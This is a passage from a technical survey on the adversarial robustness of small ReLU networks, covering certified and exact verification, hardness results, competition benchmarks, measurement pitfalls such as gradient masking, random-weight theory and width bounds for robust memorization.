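The right-hand side equals 1.7 at (2, 1) and can fall by at most 0.8 × (0.1875 + 1.8125) = 1.6 within the ball. The score is therefore at least 0.1 throughout the ball, so the network is robust at a radius of 0.8. For other radii between 0.5 and 1.5, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 3ε, which is positive for ε below 5/6 (about 0.83).

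*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the lines separately for each unit and includes Fast-Lin as a special case. For an unstable ReLU, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the function, so CROWN can choose a better lower line than Fast-Lin's. In the example, the unstable unit has a negative output weight, so only the upper line matters and CROWN also stops at 5/6. On larger networks, its certified radii are larger than Fast-Lin's. CROWN also handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan units, so an experimenter can use the same method on networks with different activation functions.

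### Exact verification

A complete verifier eventually finds either a misclassified point or a proof that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues' method, for example, turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear inequalities in which some variables may take only whole values. For a ReLU with input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and output y, it adds a variable a that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on:

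- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z,
- y ≤ u · a,
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a),
- a is 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, and since y ≥ z, y = z. If a = 0, y ≤ u · a becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be zero and z cannot be positive. The inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly. The ℓ∞ ball and the layers' weighted sums are already linear, so the solver only has to look for a point in the ball where a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.

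A solver normally begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed problem has no solution with a wrong label, the network is robust. Otherwise, the solver has found either a real misclassified point or one that only the relaxation allows. In the second case, it branches by picking an unstable unit, setting a to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in the other, and bounding each copy again.

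At a radius of 0.9, the relaxation of the example network gives a minimum score of 2.5 − 2.7 = −0.2 and settles nothing. Branching on the second unit does:

- If the unit is off, then x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 1.1, and the score x₁ + x₂ is at least 2.2.
- If the unit is on, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2 because x₂ cannot fall below 0.1.

Both minimums are positive, so the network is robust at a radius of 0.9. The same two cases prove robustness at every radius below 1. At a radius of 1.1, the second case contains the point (2, −0.1), which has a score of −0.2.

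| Method | What it establishes about the example |
|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD | margin is at most 1 |
| Interval bounds | margin is at least 0.5 |
| Fast-Lin or CROWN | margin is at least 0.83 |
| Branching on one unit | margin is exactly 1 |

Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so k unstable units can require 2ᵏ cases. A network with 100 hidden units could in principle need 2¹⁰⁰ cases for a single image. But stable units need no branching, and their number depends on the weights and the radius as well as the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The first had two hidden layers of 200 units and had undergone adversarial training. On average, only 55 of its 400 units were unstable, and verification took 3.7 seconds per image. The second had a single hidden layer of 500 units and had undergone a different kind of robust training.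 On average, 298 of its units were unstable, and verification took 312 seconds per image. This time would have been longer without a 20-minute limit, which cut off verification for about 16% of the images.

Finding the distance to the nearest misclassified point is harder than checking whether one exists within a fixed radius, because the solver does not start with a small ball that would make most units stable. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) tried to compute this distance in ℓ1 and succeeded only for the smaller MNIST networks. It also tested an encoding that splits each unit's inputs into groups, which solved more problems in less time than the standard encoding.

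### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Weng and colleagues recount. A method that was always exact and ran in time polynomial in the size of the network would therefore solve many problems that have no known fast method. One is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r".

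One hidden layer is enough to encode 3-SAT. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if the clause above fails and 0 if it holds, so summing one such unit per clause counts the failures. Two more units per variable compute the penalty ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The network's score is the sum of all these terms, minus ½.

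The score is positive at the input where every variable is ½, and the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around that input contains every combination of values between 0 and 1. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the score at that assignment is −½, so the network is not robust at this input. If no assignment does, the score is at least ½ throughout the ball, because moving variables away from 0 and 1 adds at least as much to the score in penalties as it can remove from a failed clause's contribution. Deciding whether the network is robust at this one input is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. With c clauses and v variables, the hidden layer has only c + 2v units.

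Approximation is also hard. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified ℓ1 distance within a factor of about ln N of the true one, where N is the number of neurons. These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and accurate on every network, but a particular trained network may be much easier.

### How far apart the numbers were on early MNIST networks

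Weng and colleagues compared certificates, exact distances and attacks on several MNIST networks, averaging the results over 100 test images. For each image, they chose a wrong label at random and required the perturbation to make the network output that label, so the distances are larger than those to the nearest wrong label. The exact distances come from Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, which could handle only MNIST networks with fewer than about 100 neurons. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm.

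| Layers × units | Product of layer constants | Fast-Lin certificate | Exact distance | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | – | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 × 20 | – | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.00263 | 0.031 | too slow | 0.129 |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.00007 | 0.022 | too slow | 0.148 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.00001 | 0.008 | too slow | 0.130 |

On the two small networks, the attack overestimated the exact distance by 4% and 19%, while the certificate was too small by factors of 2.5 and 3. The attack was therefore much more accurate, although only the certificate provided a guarantee. Solving a full linear program instead of using Fast-Lin's shortcut barely helped in ℓ∞, raising the certificate for the 2 × 20 network from 0.031 to 0.032. It helped more in ℓ2, raising the certificate from 0.63 to 0.92.

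In the small networks, the apparent effect of depth can also depend on how robustness is measured. With the third layer, the exact distance fell by 12% and the certificate by 26%, while the attack distance rose by about 1%. An experimenter using only the certificate would have reported about twice the actual drop, and one using only the attack would have reported no drop. With only one network of each depth, the 12% itself may be due to chance. On the wide networks, the certificate fell to about a quarter of its value between two and four layers, while the attack distance hardly changed. The exact distance lies between the two, but nobody had computed it for these networks.

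Tjeng and colleagues made the comparison at a fixed ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Their adversarially trained MLP with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassified 4.02% of the clean test images. PGD raised the error to 9.03%, and the exact robust error was 9.74%. The best earlier certificate guaranteed only that this error was at most 15.41%. Verifying all 10,000 test images took about ten hours on eight processors.

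On the MLP with 500 hidden units, PGD found an error of 11.51%. The verifier found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the images and could not rule them out for a further 16%, so the upper bound on the error was 30.81%. If images that a network gets wrong without any attack count as vulnerable, PGD missed at least 19.8% of the vulnerable images on this network and 7.3% on the other. An error that differs between networks affects a comparison more than a uniform error would.

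### What current verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most successful tools combined linear relaxation on graphics processors with branching. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also tightens its bounds by adjusting the slopes of CROWN's lines with gradient ascent.

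Four of the benchmarks are small fully connected ReLU networks. One entrant, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It runs PGD and then computes CROWN-style bounds, with no branching, so its results show how much the more elaborate methods add.

| Benchmark | Networks | Problems | Best tools | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 inputs, 300 hidden units in 6 layers | 186 | 100% | 49.5% |
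| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 inputs, 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 1,080 | 100% | 76.2% |
| SAT ReLU (encoded 3-SAT formulas) | 2 to 100 inputs, 1 hidden layer | 100 | 100% | 65.0% |
| CORA (image classification) | 784 or 3,072 inputs, 7 hidden layers of 250 units | 180 | 84.4% | 81.7% |

Verification of small networks has improved greatly. In 2017, a single query on an ACAS Xu-type network could take hours. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes each. Four tools solved every problem in the SAT ReLU benchmark, even though it encodes the kind of formula used in the hardness proof.

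The CORA networks are closest to the MLPs in this field's experiments, since they include MNIST classifiers with 575,000 parameters. They are less tractable than the figure of 84.4% suggests, because most of the solved problems were solved by finding counterexamples. The two best tools each found counterexamples for 127 problems, proved robustness for 25, and left 28 open, so they proved robustness in fewer than half of the problems without a known counterexample. These results combine networks trained in the ordinary way with networks trained in two ways meant to ease verification. The benchmark's designers limited each problem to about 30 seconds to encourage fast verification, so an experimenter who can spend minutes or hours per image should be able to settle more.

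On safeNLP, SuperSimple's PGD attack found all 662 counterexamples, but its bounds proved only 161 of the 418 robust cases. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed some problems in another benchmark, SoundnessBench, to have counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples and SuperSimple found none. PGD can therefore miss nearly all counterexamples, but these results don't show how often it does so on networks that weren't designed to fool it.

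Verifiers can be wrong too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on safeNLP. α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, gave none. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such simple check for a claim of robustness. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the network runs in finite precision. The label of a point very close to the decision boundary can therefore depend on the software that runs the network.

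### How a measurement can fake an architecture effect

One network can look more robust than another simply because the attack or certificate works less well on one of them.

#### Gradients that lead nowhere

A gradient-based attack can fail because the gradient is zero or uninformative, even when a misclassified point is close. Researchers call this gradient masking. The example network shows it at the input (−2, 1) if we add 0.1 to the network's output. Both hidden units are off there, so the score is 0.1, the gradient is exactly zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged at every radius. Yet the margin is only 1.55. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by slightly more than that switches on the second unit and makes the score negative.

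PGD can escape because it starts from a random point, but in the ball of radius 2 only one start in 32 lands where the second unit is on, and the search ends in the flat region from all the others. A single run therefore has about a 3% chance of finding the error, and 100 runs have about a 96% chance. If changing the width, initialization or activation function leaves more units off around the data, the same attack with the same number of starts becomes weaker, and the network looks more robust.

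Saturation can have the same effect. A sigmoid unit with a large positive or negative input has a nearly flat response, and the gradient shrinks further each time it passes back through a layer of such units. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still work when the gradient is small. It fails when rounding turns the gradient into zero, or when the slope at the input poorly predicts the function's behavior farther away.

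The loss can saturate even if the hidden units do not. Multiplying the output weights of the original example by 100 leaves the decision boundary unchanged but raises the score at (2, 1) to 200. The gradient of the usual logistic loss then contains a factor of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM therefore stops working, although the network's margin is still 1. Wider or longer-trained networks may have larger scores and so be harder to attack for this reason alone. Attacking the difference between two scores instead of the loss removes the problem.

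Some networks have no useful gradient. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) trained an MLP to minimize the number of errors directly, instead of a smooth loss, and compared it with an ordinary MLP and a binarized network. Two attacks that need only the predicted labels had to move images much farther to fool the new network, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. But one attack, HopSkipJump, consistently found shorter distances than the other, so the other attack overestimated the true margins, and HopSkipJump may have too. The longer distances could mean that the new network is more robust, or that both attacks perform badly on it.

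Schott and colleagues took more precautions with their own MNIST model. They used attacks based on gradients, scores, labels alone and adversarial examples transferred from other models, in several norms, and designed another attack to exploit the structure of their defense. Even if all of these attacks fail, that doesn't prove the model is robust, but it makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the failures.

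#### Attacks that weaken near the radius

Even without masking, PGD misses more errors when the nearest one lies close to the edge of the ball, since fewer starting points lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on one convolutional architecture with certified training for four radii. At ε = 0.1, PGD found an error of 4.11%, compared with an exact value of 4.38%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 39.22% and 48.98%. They note that a network could appear robust to PGD just because many of its nearest errors lie just inside the radius. Two architectures with the same exact robust accuracy can therefore have different accuracies under PGD if one has more margins just below ε. Measuring at several radii helps reveal this.

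#### Certificates that depend on how the network computes

Two networks with different weights and units can compute the same function and therefore be equally robust, but their certificates may differ. Relusplitter, another VNN-COMP benchmark, rewrites a network into an equivalent one that has fewer stable units and is harder to verify. An incomplete verifier could then certify the original network but fail to certify the rewritten one.

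Tjeng and colleagues found a milder case when they took their MLP with 500 hidden units and set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero. The clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The upper bound on the robust error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, largely because the verifier ran out of time on 3% of the images instead of 16%. The share of images with a known adversarial example rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%.

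Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, while training with interval bounds produces networks that are easier to verify. A difference in certified accuracy between the two kinds therefore reflects both robustness and ease of verification. The same applies when comparing networks of different depths, because interval and linear bounds both get looser with each layer. Only a complete verifier that finishes on nearly every image avoids this problem, which is a good reason to keep the networks small.

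#### Unequal clean accuracy

Many studies measure robustness only on the images that a network classifies correctly, which can reverse a ranking. If network A has a clean accuracy of 98% and a robust accuracy of 60%, and network B has 90% and 58%, then A is robust on 61% of the images it classifies correctly and B on 64%. B seems better only because it misclassifies more of the difficult images without any attack, and the measurement excludes those images. Average margins over correctly classified images have the same flaw. Comparing the networks on the images that both classify correctly removes this flaw, and reporting clean and robust accuracy over the whole test set shows how much of the difference exists without any attack.

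## Adversarial examples in networks with random weights

A multilayer perceptron has adversarial examples even before training. When its weights are random and its input has many dimensions, a small, well-chosen change to the input almost always flips the network's prediction. An untrained network is right only by chance, so theorems on this subject compare its predictions on the original and changed inputs. They therefore concern the distance to the decision boundary rather than robust accuracy.

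### One gradient step

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of m units and one output, whose sign gives the class:

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_mψ(w_m·x)) / √m.

Here ψ is the activation function. The entries of each weight vector w are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1/d, each output weight a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are no biases. The input x has an ℓ2 norm of √d, as it would if its coordinates had a typical size of 1. For ReLU units, the calculation goes as follows:

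1. Each hidden unit receives w·x, a sum of d small independent terms, which is a normal variable with variance 1. About half of the units are therefore on.
2. The output adds m terms with random signs. Each term has a mean square of ½, so the sum has a mean square of m/2, and dividing by √m brings this down to ½. The output has a typical size of about 0.7.
3. The gradient ∇f(x) adds the vectors a·w of the units that are on, again divided by √m. Each vector has a length of about 1, and their signs are random, so the squared lengths add up to about m/2 before the division. The gradient has a length of about 0.7.

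If the network were exactly linear, a step of length |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≈ 1 along the gradient would bring the output to zero. The input has norm √d, so the step is about 1/√d of the input's norm, or 3.6% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. This fraction does not depend on the width m. It also does not depend on the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight in both layers multiplies the output by four without changing its sign.

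Networks with random weights have adversarial examples because their gradients are poorly aligned with their inputs. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so its output is the product of the gradient's length, the input's length and the cosine of the angle between them. With random weights, the gradient points in a random direction, which in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to x, with a cosine of about 1/√d. The output is therefore small compared with how fast it can change. A large margin at x would require a gradient much better aligned with x than a random direction is.

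The same arithmetic works for the ℓ∞ ball. The gradient's entries are roughly normal, so their absolute values add up to about 0.8√d times the gradient's length, or 22 times for d = 784. If pixels have a typical size of 1, moving each one by about 0.045 in the harmful direction then brings the output to zero.

Bubeck and colleagues note that an attack on a ReLU network also works if it follows the direction a₁w₁ + … + a_mw_m instead of the gradient at x. This direction is the same for every input. It makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the gradient, so the step has to be about 1.4 times as long.

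### Whether the gradient holds along the step

The calculation assumes that the gradient at x still describes the network a short distance away. For ReLU units this is not obvious, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues show how much change the attack can tolerate. If a step should change the output by η according to the gradient at x, the actual change differs from η by at most

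|η| × (largest change in the gradient within the step's length) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

Suppose a step of length 2 in a 784-dimensional input space is meant to take the output from f to −f. If the step is in a fixed direction perpendicular to x, it turns the input by about 4 degrees and switches about 2.3% of the units on or off. This changes the gradient by about 21% of its length, so the output still changes sign and lands between −0.57f and −1.43f.

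However, the attacker's direction depends on the same weights that determine which units switch, so the step might switch far more units than a typical step would. Most of the work in the proofs is ruling this out.

### Which shapes the theorems cover

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. Bubeck and colleagues then treated wide networks with one hidden layer. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended that result to more layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, and Montanari and Wu (2023) removed the upper limit on width in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*. In all four results, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is about 1/√d of the input's norm, up to constants and slowly growing factors.

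| Result | Hidden layers | Widths | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | any fixed number | each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | ReLU | many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | 1 | from about d·log²d to about exp(d^0.24) for ReLU; anything below exponential in d for smooth functions | ReLU or smooth | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | any fixed number | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | one gradient step |
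| Montanari and Wu | any fixed number | any, as long as they grow with d | nearly any non-constant function | one gradient step |

Daniely and Schacham prove that the gradient stays large everywhere near x, without addressing whether it keeps its direction. It stays large because a random matrix that greatly reduces the dimension keeps its full range of outputs even without many of its columns. An attacker who keeps following the current gradient therefore changes the output at a steady rate until its sign flips.

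The proof for a single gradient step needs a bound on the change in the gradient that holds for every point of a ball around x at once. Bubeck and colleagues obtain it by checking a fine grid of points and then the gaps between them. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension, which leads to their limits on width. For networks with several layers, Bartlett and colleagues place a new grid at each layer that has fewer units than every earlier layer, because the image of the ball has fewer dimensions there.

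Montanari and Wu need the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. They split the first weight matrix into the part that acts on x, which alone determines the inputs to the hidden units, and a remainder that is independent of that part. Conditioning on which units are on doesn't change the remainder's distribution, so they can compute the output at the attacked point directly. This settled the question for ReLU networks with widths close to d and widths exponential in d, which Bubeck and colleagues had left open. Exponentially wide random networks are no more robust than narrower ones.

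Some condition on the norm of the input is still needed when the activation function is not ReLU. Montanari and Wu give the example max(0, z − 1). If the input's norm is very small, no hidden unit reaches the threshold, and a small perturbation does not change the output.

Daniely and Schacham stress that, in their result, the network causes the adversarial examples. On the concentric spheres, the spread of the data forces any classifier with a given error rate to have errors close to most points. Their theorem, by contrast, holds for any input distribution, including those on which some other classifier has no adversarial examples.

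### What the theorems give for an MNIST-sized network

These results describe what happens as d grows, and we can conclude little from them about d = 784 if we take their conditions literally. With all unspecified constants set to 1, the ReLU theorem of Bubeck and colleagues requires the number of hidden units to be both at least 35,000 and at most 27, so it covers no network with 784 inputs.

In experiments, Bubeck and colleagues drew random networks and random inputs, computed one gradient and searched for the shortest step along it that flipped the sign of the network's output. With one hidden layer, this attack succeeded on all 10,000 samples once both the input dimension and the width exceeded 50. The step size needed and the length of the gradient stayed roughly constant as either the dimension or the width grew. The same held for up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed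 larger dimensions and widths before every attack succeeded.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, has a simpler argument that does give numbers. It applies to networks without biases whose activation functions are odd, meaning ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), as with tanh:

1. Rotating the input has the same effect on the first layer as rotating its weights, and random normal weights have no preferred direction. A fixed input is therefore no different from a random point on the sphere of the same radius.
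2. The network as a whole is odd, so it gives each sign on exactly half of the sphere, apart from points where the output is zero.
3. In high dimension, nearly every point of a sphere is close to any set that covers half of it.

Only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as they do not depend on the first. For a tanh network with 784 inputs, Daniely's bound gives at least a 90% chance that some perturbation no larger than 35% of the input's norm changes the sign of the output. The constants are loose. Using the sharp version of the third step, in which the worst case is a half-sphere, reduces the 35% to about 6%. Unlike the gradient arguments, this proof provides no way to find the adversarial example. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of constant depth.

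Within the ranges that the theorems and experiments cover, changing the width or moderately changing the depth does not make a random network robust. In the theorems, the perturbed input can be any real vector, whereas pixel values in a valid image cannot be negative. On a mostly black MNIST image, about half of the gradient's entries would push black pixels below zero. An attacker who has to keep the image valid cannot use those entries and needs a step about 1.4 times as long, which is still a small fraction of the input's norm.

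### Extreme depth

Bartlett and colleagues prove that adversarial examples disappear from random ReLU networks that are deep enough, and the constants in their bounds worsen exponentially with the number of layers. Their theorem on deep networks requires at least d³ hidden layers, or 482 million for d = 784, and each layer must have far more units than the network has layers. With probability at least 90%, such a network gives almost the same output for every input of a given norm.

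This happens because each random ReLU layer brings the directions of any two inputs closer together. If the angle between them is θ, the cosine of the angle after a wide layer is

sin θ / π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine between their hidden representations rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over the first three layers, and tends to 1 with depth. In that limit, the network has no adversarial examples because it assigns every input the same class, as a constant classifier does, which also makes it useless for classification.

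Montanari and Wu point out that this robustness depends on the network giving every input the same sign. If a very deep network gives each sign on a substantial share of the sphere, most inputs must lie near the boundary, as in Daniely's argument. It is less clear that one gradient step would find the errors, since the function becomes rougher as layers are added. Nobody knows how quickly sensitivity declines as depth grows from a few layers to d³.

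### How close the boundary can get, and random noise

The decision boundary of a random network is close to the input, but not much closer than 1/√d of the input's norm, where d is the input dimension. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) prove that in infinitely wide random networks the distance is, with high probability, at least of this order in every ℓp norm, up to logarithmic factors. In random residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, the measured distances followed the predicted scaling from about 100 input dimensions upward.

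A perturbation is much less likely to change the classification if its direction is chosen without looking at the weights. For an infinitely wide fully connected network, De Palma and colleagues' bound implies that a step of up to 6% of the input's norm in any one such direction has at most a 10% chance of crossing the decision boundary. This 6% distance does not shrink as d grows, whereas the attacker's step does.

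Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, gives an estimate for random noise that holds for trained and untrained networks alike. If the noise has length r, the probability that it changes the class is at most

N · exp(−a²d / 2r²),

where N is the total number of units, however they are arranged in layers, and a is the distance from the input to the nearest place where the network stops being linear or changes its answer. For 784 inputs and 101 units, the bound is below 1% for noise up to 6.5 times as long as a. This does not conflict with the theorems about attacks, which concern chosen perturbations.

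Kůrková concludes that robustness to noise falls only mildly as units are added. The formula understates the drop, because a, the distance from the input to the nearest point at which some unit switches, also shrinks. In a random network with 100 hidden units and an input of norm 28, a is typically about 0.01, although the decision boundary is about 1 away. The bound then covers noise only up to a length of about 0.08. With 1,000 units, a is about ten times smaller.

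Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that one gradient step with length about 1/√d times the input's norm is also enough to find an adversarial example in convolutional networks with random weights, constant depth and smooth activation functions.

### Few inputs, and trained weights

The theorems guarantee little for networks with few inputs. A step of 1/√d times the input's norm is 71% of that norm for two inputs (d = 2) and 45% for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. A change that large can easily alter the true label, so it hardly counts as adversarial. The gradient is also less likely to stay the same over such a long step.

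Trained weights are harder to analyze because they depend on the data, and all of the proofs rely on randomness that training can remove. The proofs can be extended to networks that have been trained a small amount. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, consider networks with one hidden ReLU layer in which no unit's weight vector has moved farther than a constant times 1/√m from its starting point. Training that stays this close to initialization is called "lazy". They prove that one gradient step on the input still flips the network's answer, for widths between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24). The result holds for all such networks at once, so it applies to any training algorithm that stays within the limit, including adversarial training. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) likewise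 finds that a large random initialization makes a lazily trained network less robust.

Wang and colleagues then tested networks outside the limit, training them to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. They trained against PGD and, after every update, pulled back any weight vector that had moved more than a set distance. For perturbations of 20% of the input's norm, robust accuracy under PGD dropped quickly to zero when that distance was below about 25/√m. Just above that value, training produced networks that withstood PGD on every test image. Withstanding PGD does not prove that a network is robust, but a weak attack alone cannot easily explain such an abrupt change.

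For 1,000 units, a movement of 25/√m is 0.79. Each weight vector starts with a length of about 28, so a change of less than 3% per unit was enough. Such a small change can matter because training coordinates it across units. If every unit shifts by 0.79 along a common direction u, with the sign of its output weight, the 500 or so active units together add about 12.5(u·x) to the output. The random weights contribute about 0.7 because their contributions mostly cancel.

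Ordinary training does not necessarily use this freedom. Daniely and Schacham scaled MNIST images to a norm of 28 and trained networks with 100 units per hidden layer to tell odd digits from even ones. For most images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of distance, only a few times the distance predicted for random weights. De Palma and colleagues found that training residual networks hardly changed the typical distance to an adversarial example for MNIST images, but reduced it to roughly a third of its original value for CIFAR-10 images.

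## The smallest network that can fit data robustly

Most networks with random weights have a decision boundary close to the input, and ordinary training often leaves it there. A network of the same shape might still have robust weights that nobody has found. Theorists study this possibility on a finite training set. A network *memorizes* the set if it gives every training input its label. It *robustly memorizes* the set if it gives that label to every point in the ε-ball around each training input, so that its robust accuracy on the training data is 100%. The theorems concern how large a network must be to have suitable weights for every data set of n points in d dimensions.

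For a given n and d, the required network size depends on ε only through the robustness ratio ρ, which is ε divided by half the separation. This is because multiplying every input by 10 multiplies both ε and the separation by 10, and a network can undo this by dividing its first-layer weights by 10. Some papers divide ε by the full separation instead, so their ratios are doubled here.

### Fitting the points alone

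Plain memorization (ρ = 0) can take very few parameters. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) construct ReLU networks of width 12 that fit any n mildly separated points with about √n parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, √n is about 245.

No construction can do much better, because the VC dimension of ReLU networks with P parameters is at most of order P². The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which the networks can produce every possible assignment of two labels. If networks with P parameters can fit any labels on n points, their VC dimension is at least n, so P must be at least of order √n.

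Networks with so few parameters are much deeper than the small MLPs in experiments, with about √n layers. Vardi and colleagues show that a network with L layers needs about n/L parameters, so one with one or two hidden layers needs about n. The deep networks also need very precise weights. A list of 60,000 arbitrary yes/no labels contains 60,000 bits of information, so 245 weights would have to hold about 245 bits each, while a standard weight has 32. Finally, so few parameters are enough only when the labels come from a finite set. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) shows that a network needs at least n parameters if the labels can be any numbers in an interval.

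### Why narrow first layers make balls collide

An MLP whose first layer has m units starts by computing m weighted sums of the input. If m is smaller than the input dimension d, the input can move in at least d − m independent directions without changing any of these sums. If a point in one training ball and a point in another differ by such a move, the first layer produces the same values for both, so the network gives them the same label. When the two balls have different labels, the network misclassifies at least one of these points, no matter how many layers follow or how wide they are.

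The first layer in effect projects the data onto m directions. A projected ball keeps its radius, but the centers of two balls are usually closer together after projection. A random projection from d dimensions to m multiplies a typical distance by about √(m/d). With m = 10 and d = 784, this factor is about 0.11, so the projections of the closest balls overlap once ρ exceeds about 0.11. Stretching the projected data afterwards does not help, because it enlarges the balls as much as the gaps between them.

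Plain memorization avoids this problem because points have no size. Projecting n points onto almost any single direction keeps them distinct, and later layers can magnify the gaps between them, however small. A constant width is therefore enough for plain memorization but not for robust memorization.

### A lower bound on the width of the first layer

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, turn the collision argument into a bound with no hidden constants. In ℓ2, there is a data set for which the first layer must have at least

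ρ² · min(n − 1, d)

units. In terms of MNIST-sized images, their data set contains one black image with one label and 784 images with the other label, each with a single pixel of brightness 1. Every bright image is at distance 1 from the black one, so half the separation is ½ and ε is ρ/2. The proof is short:

1. Let Z be the set of input changes that leave the first layer's sums unchanged. With m units, Z is a subspace of dimension at least d − m.
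2. Subtracting points in the black image's ball from points in a bright image's ball gives every point within 2ε = ρ of that bright image. To avoid a collision, each bright image must therefore be at least ρ away from Z.
3. The squared distances from the d bright images to Z add up to at most m, so their average is at most m/d. At least one bright image is therefore within √(m/d) of Z.
4. It follows that ρ ≤ √(m/d), or m ≥ ρ²d.

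With two pixels and one hidden unit, the best direction is the diagonal, on which both bright images land 0.71 from the black one. The projections of the balls around them overlap once ρ exceeds 0.71, which matches the formula. If there are more than d + 1 training points, Kim and colleagues place the extra ones far away, where they do not affect the argument.

For d = 784 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 0.25 × 784 = 196 units. These units alone have 196 × 785 = 153,860 weights and biases, about twice as many parameters as the whole 784-100-10 network. That network has only 100 hidden units, so it cannot robustly memorize this data set at any ρ above 0.36, even with more layers added after the first.

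The norm makes a large difference. In ℓ∞, Kim and colleagues prove that the first layer needs the full min(n − 1, d) units as soon as ρ exceeds ½. If m is smaller than d, some nonzero change z leaves the first layer's sums unchanged. We can scale z so that its largest entry in absolute value is 1, at some pixel j. Then z/2, which also leaves the sums unchanged, differs from the jth bright image by at most ½ in every pixel, so the balls collide once ρ is above ½.

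In ℓ1, a single unit that adds up all the pixels is enough to fit this data set robustly. A perturbation of ℓ1 size at most ε can change the sum by at most ε, so for any ρ below 1, the sum stays below ½ around the black image and above ½ around every bright one.

| ρ | First-layer units needed in ℓ1 | In ℓ2 | In ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | at least 8 | at least 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at least 196 | at least 196 |
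| 0.6 | 1 | at least 283 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 1 | at least 636 | 784 |

The jump in the ℓ∞ column may partly come from the method of proof, because the ℓ∞ bound for ρ up to ½ is carried over from ℓ2. Still, the threshold falls within the range of radii that experimenters use. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 corresponds to a ρ of 0.27 and a lower bound of 58 units, while a radius of 0.3 corresponds to a ρ of 0.81 and a lower bound of 784 units. These bounds are for the hardest data with the same ρ, not for MNIST itself.

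Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, had already shown that networks narrower than d cannot robustly fit some data sets with more than d points in ℓ∞. Their proof applies when ρ is at least 0.8.

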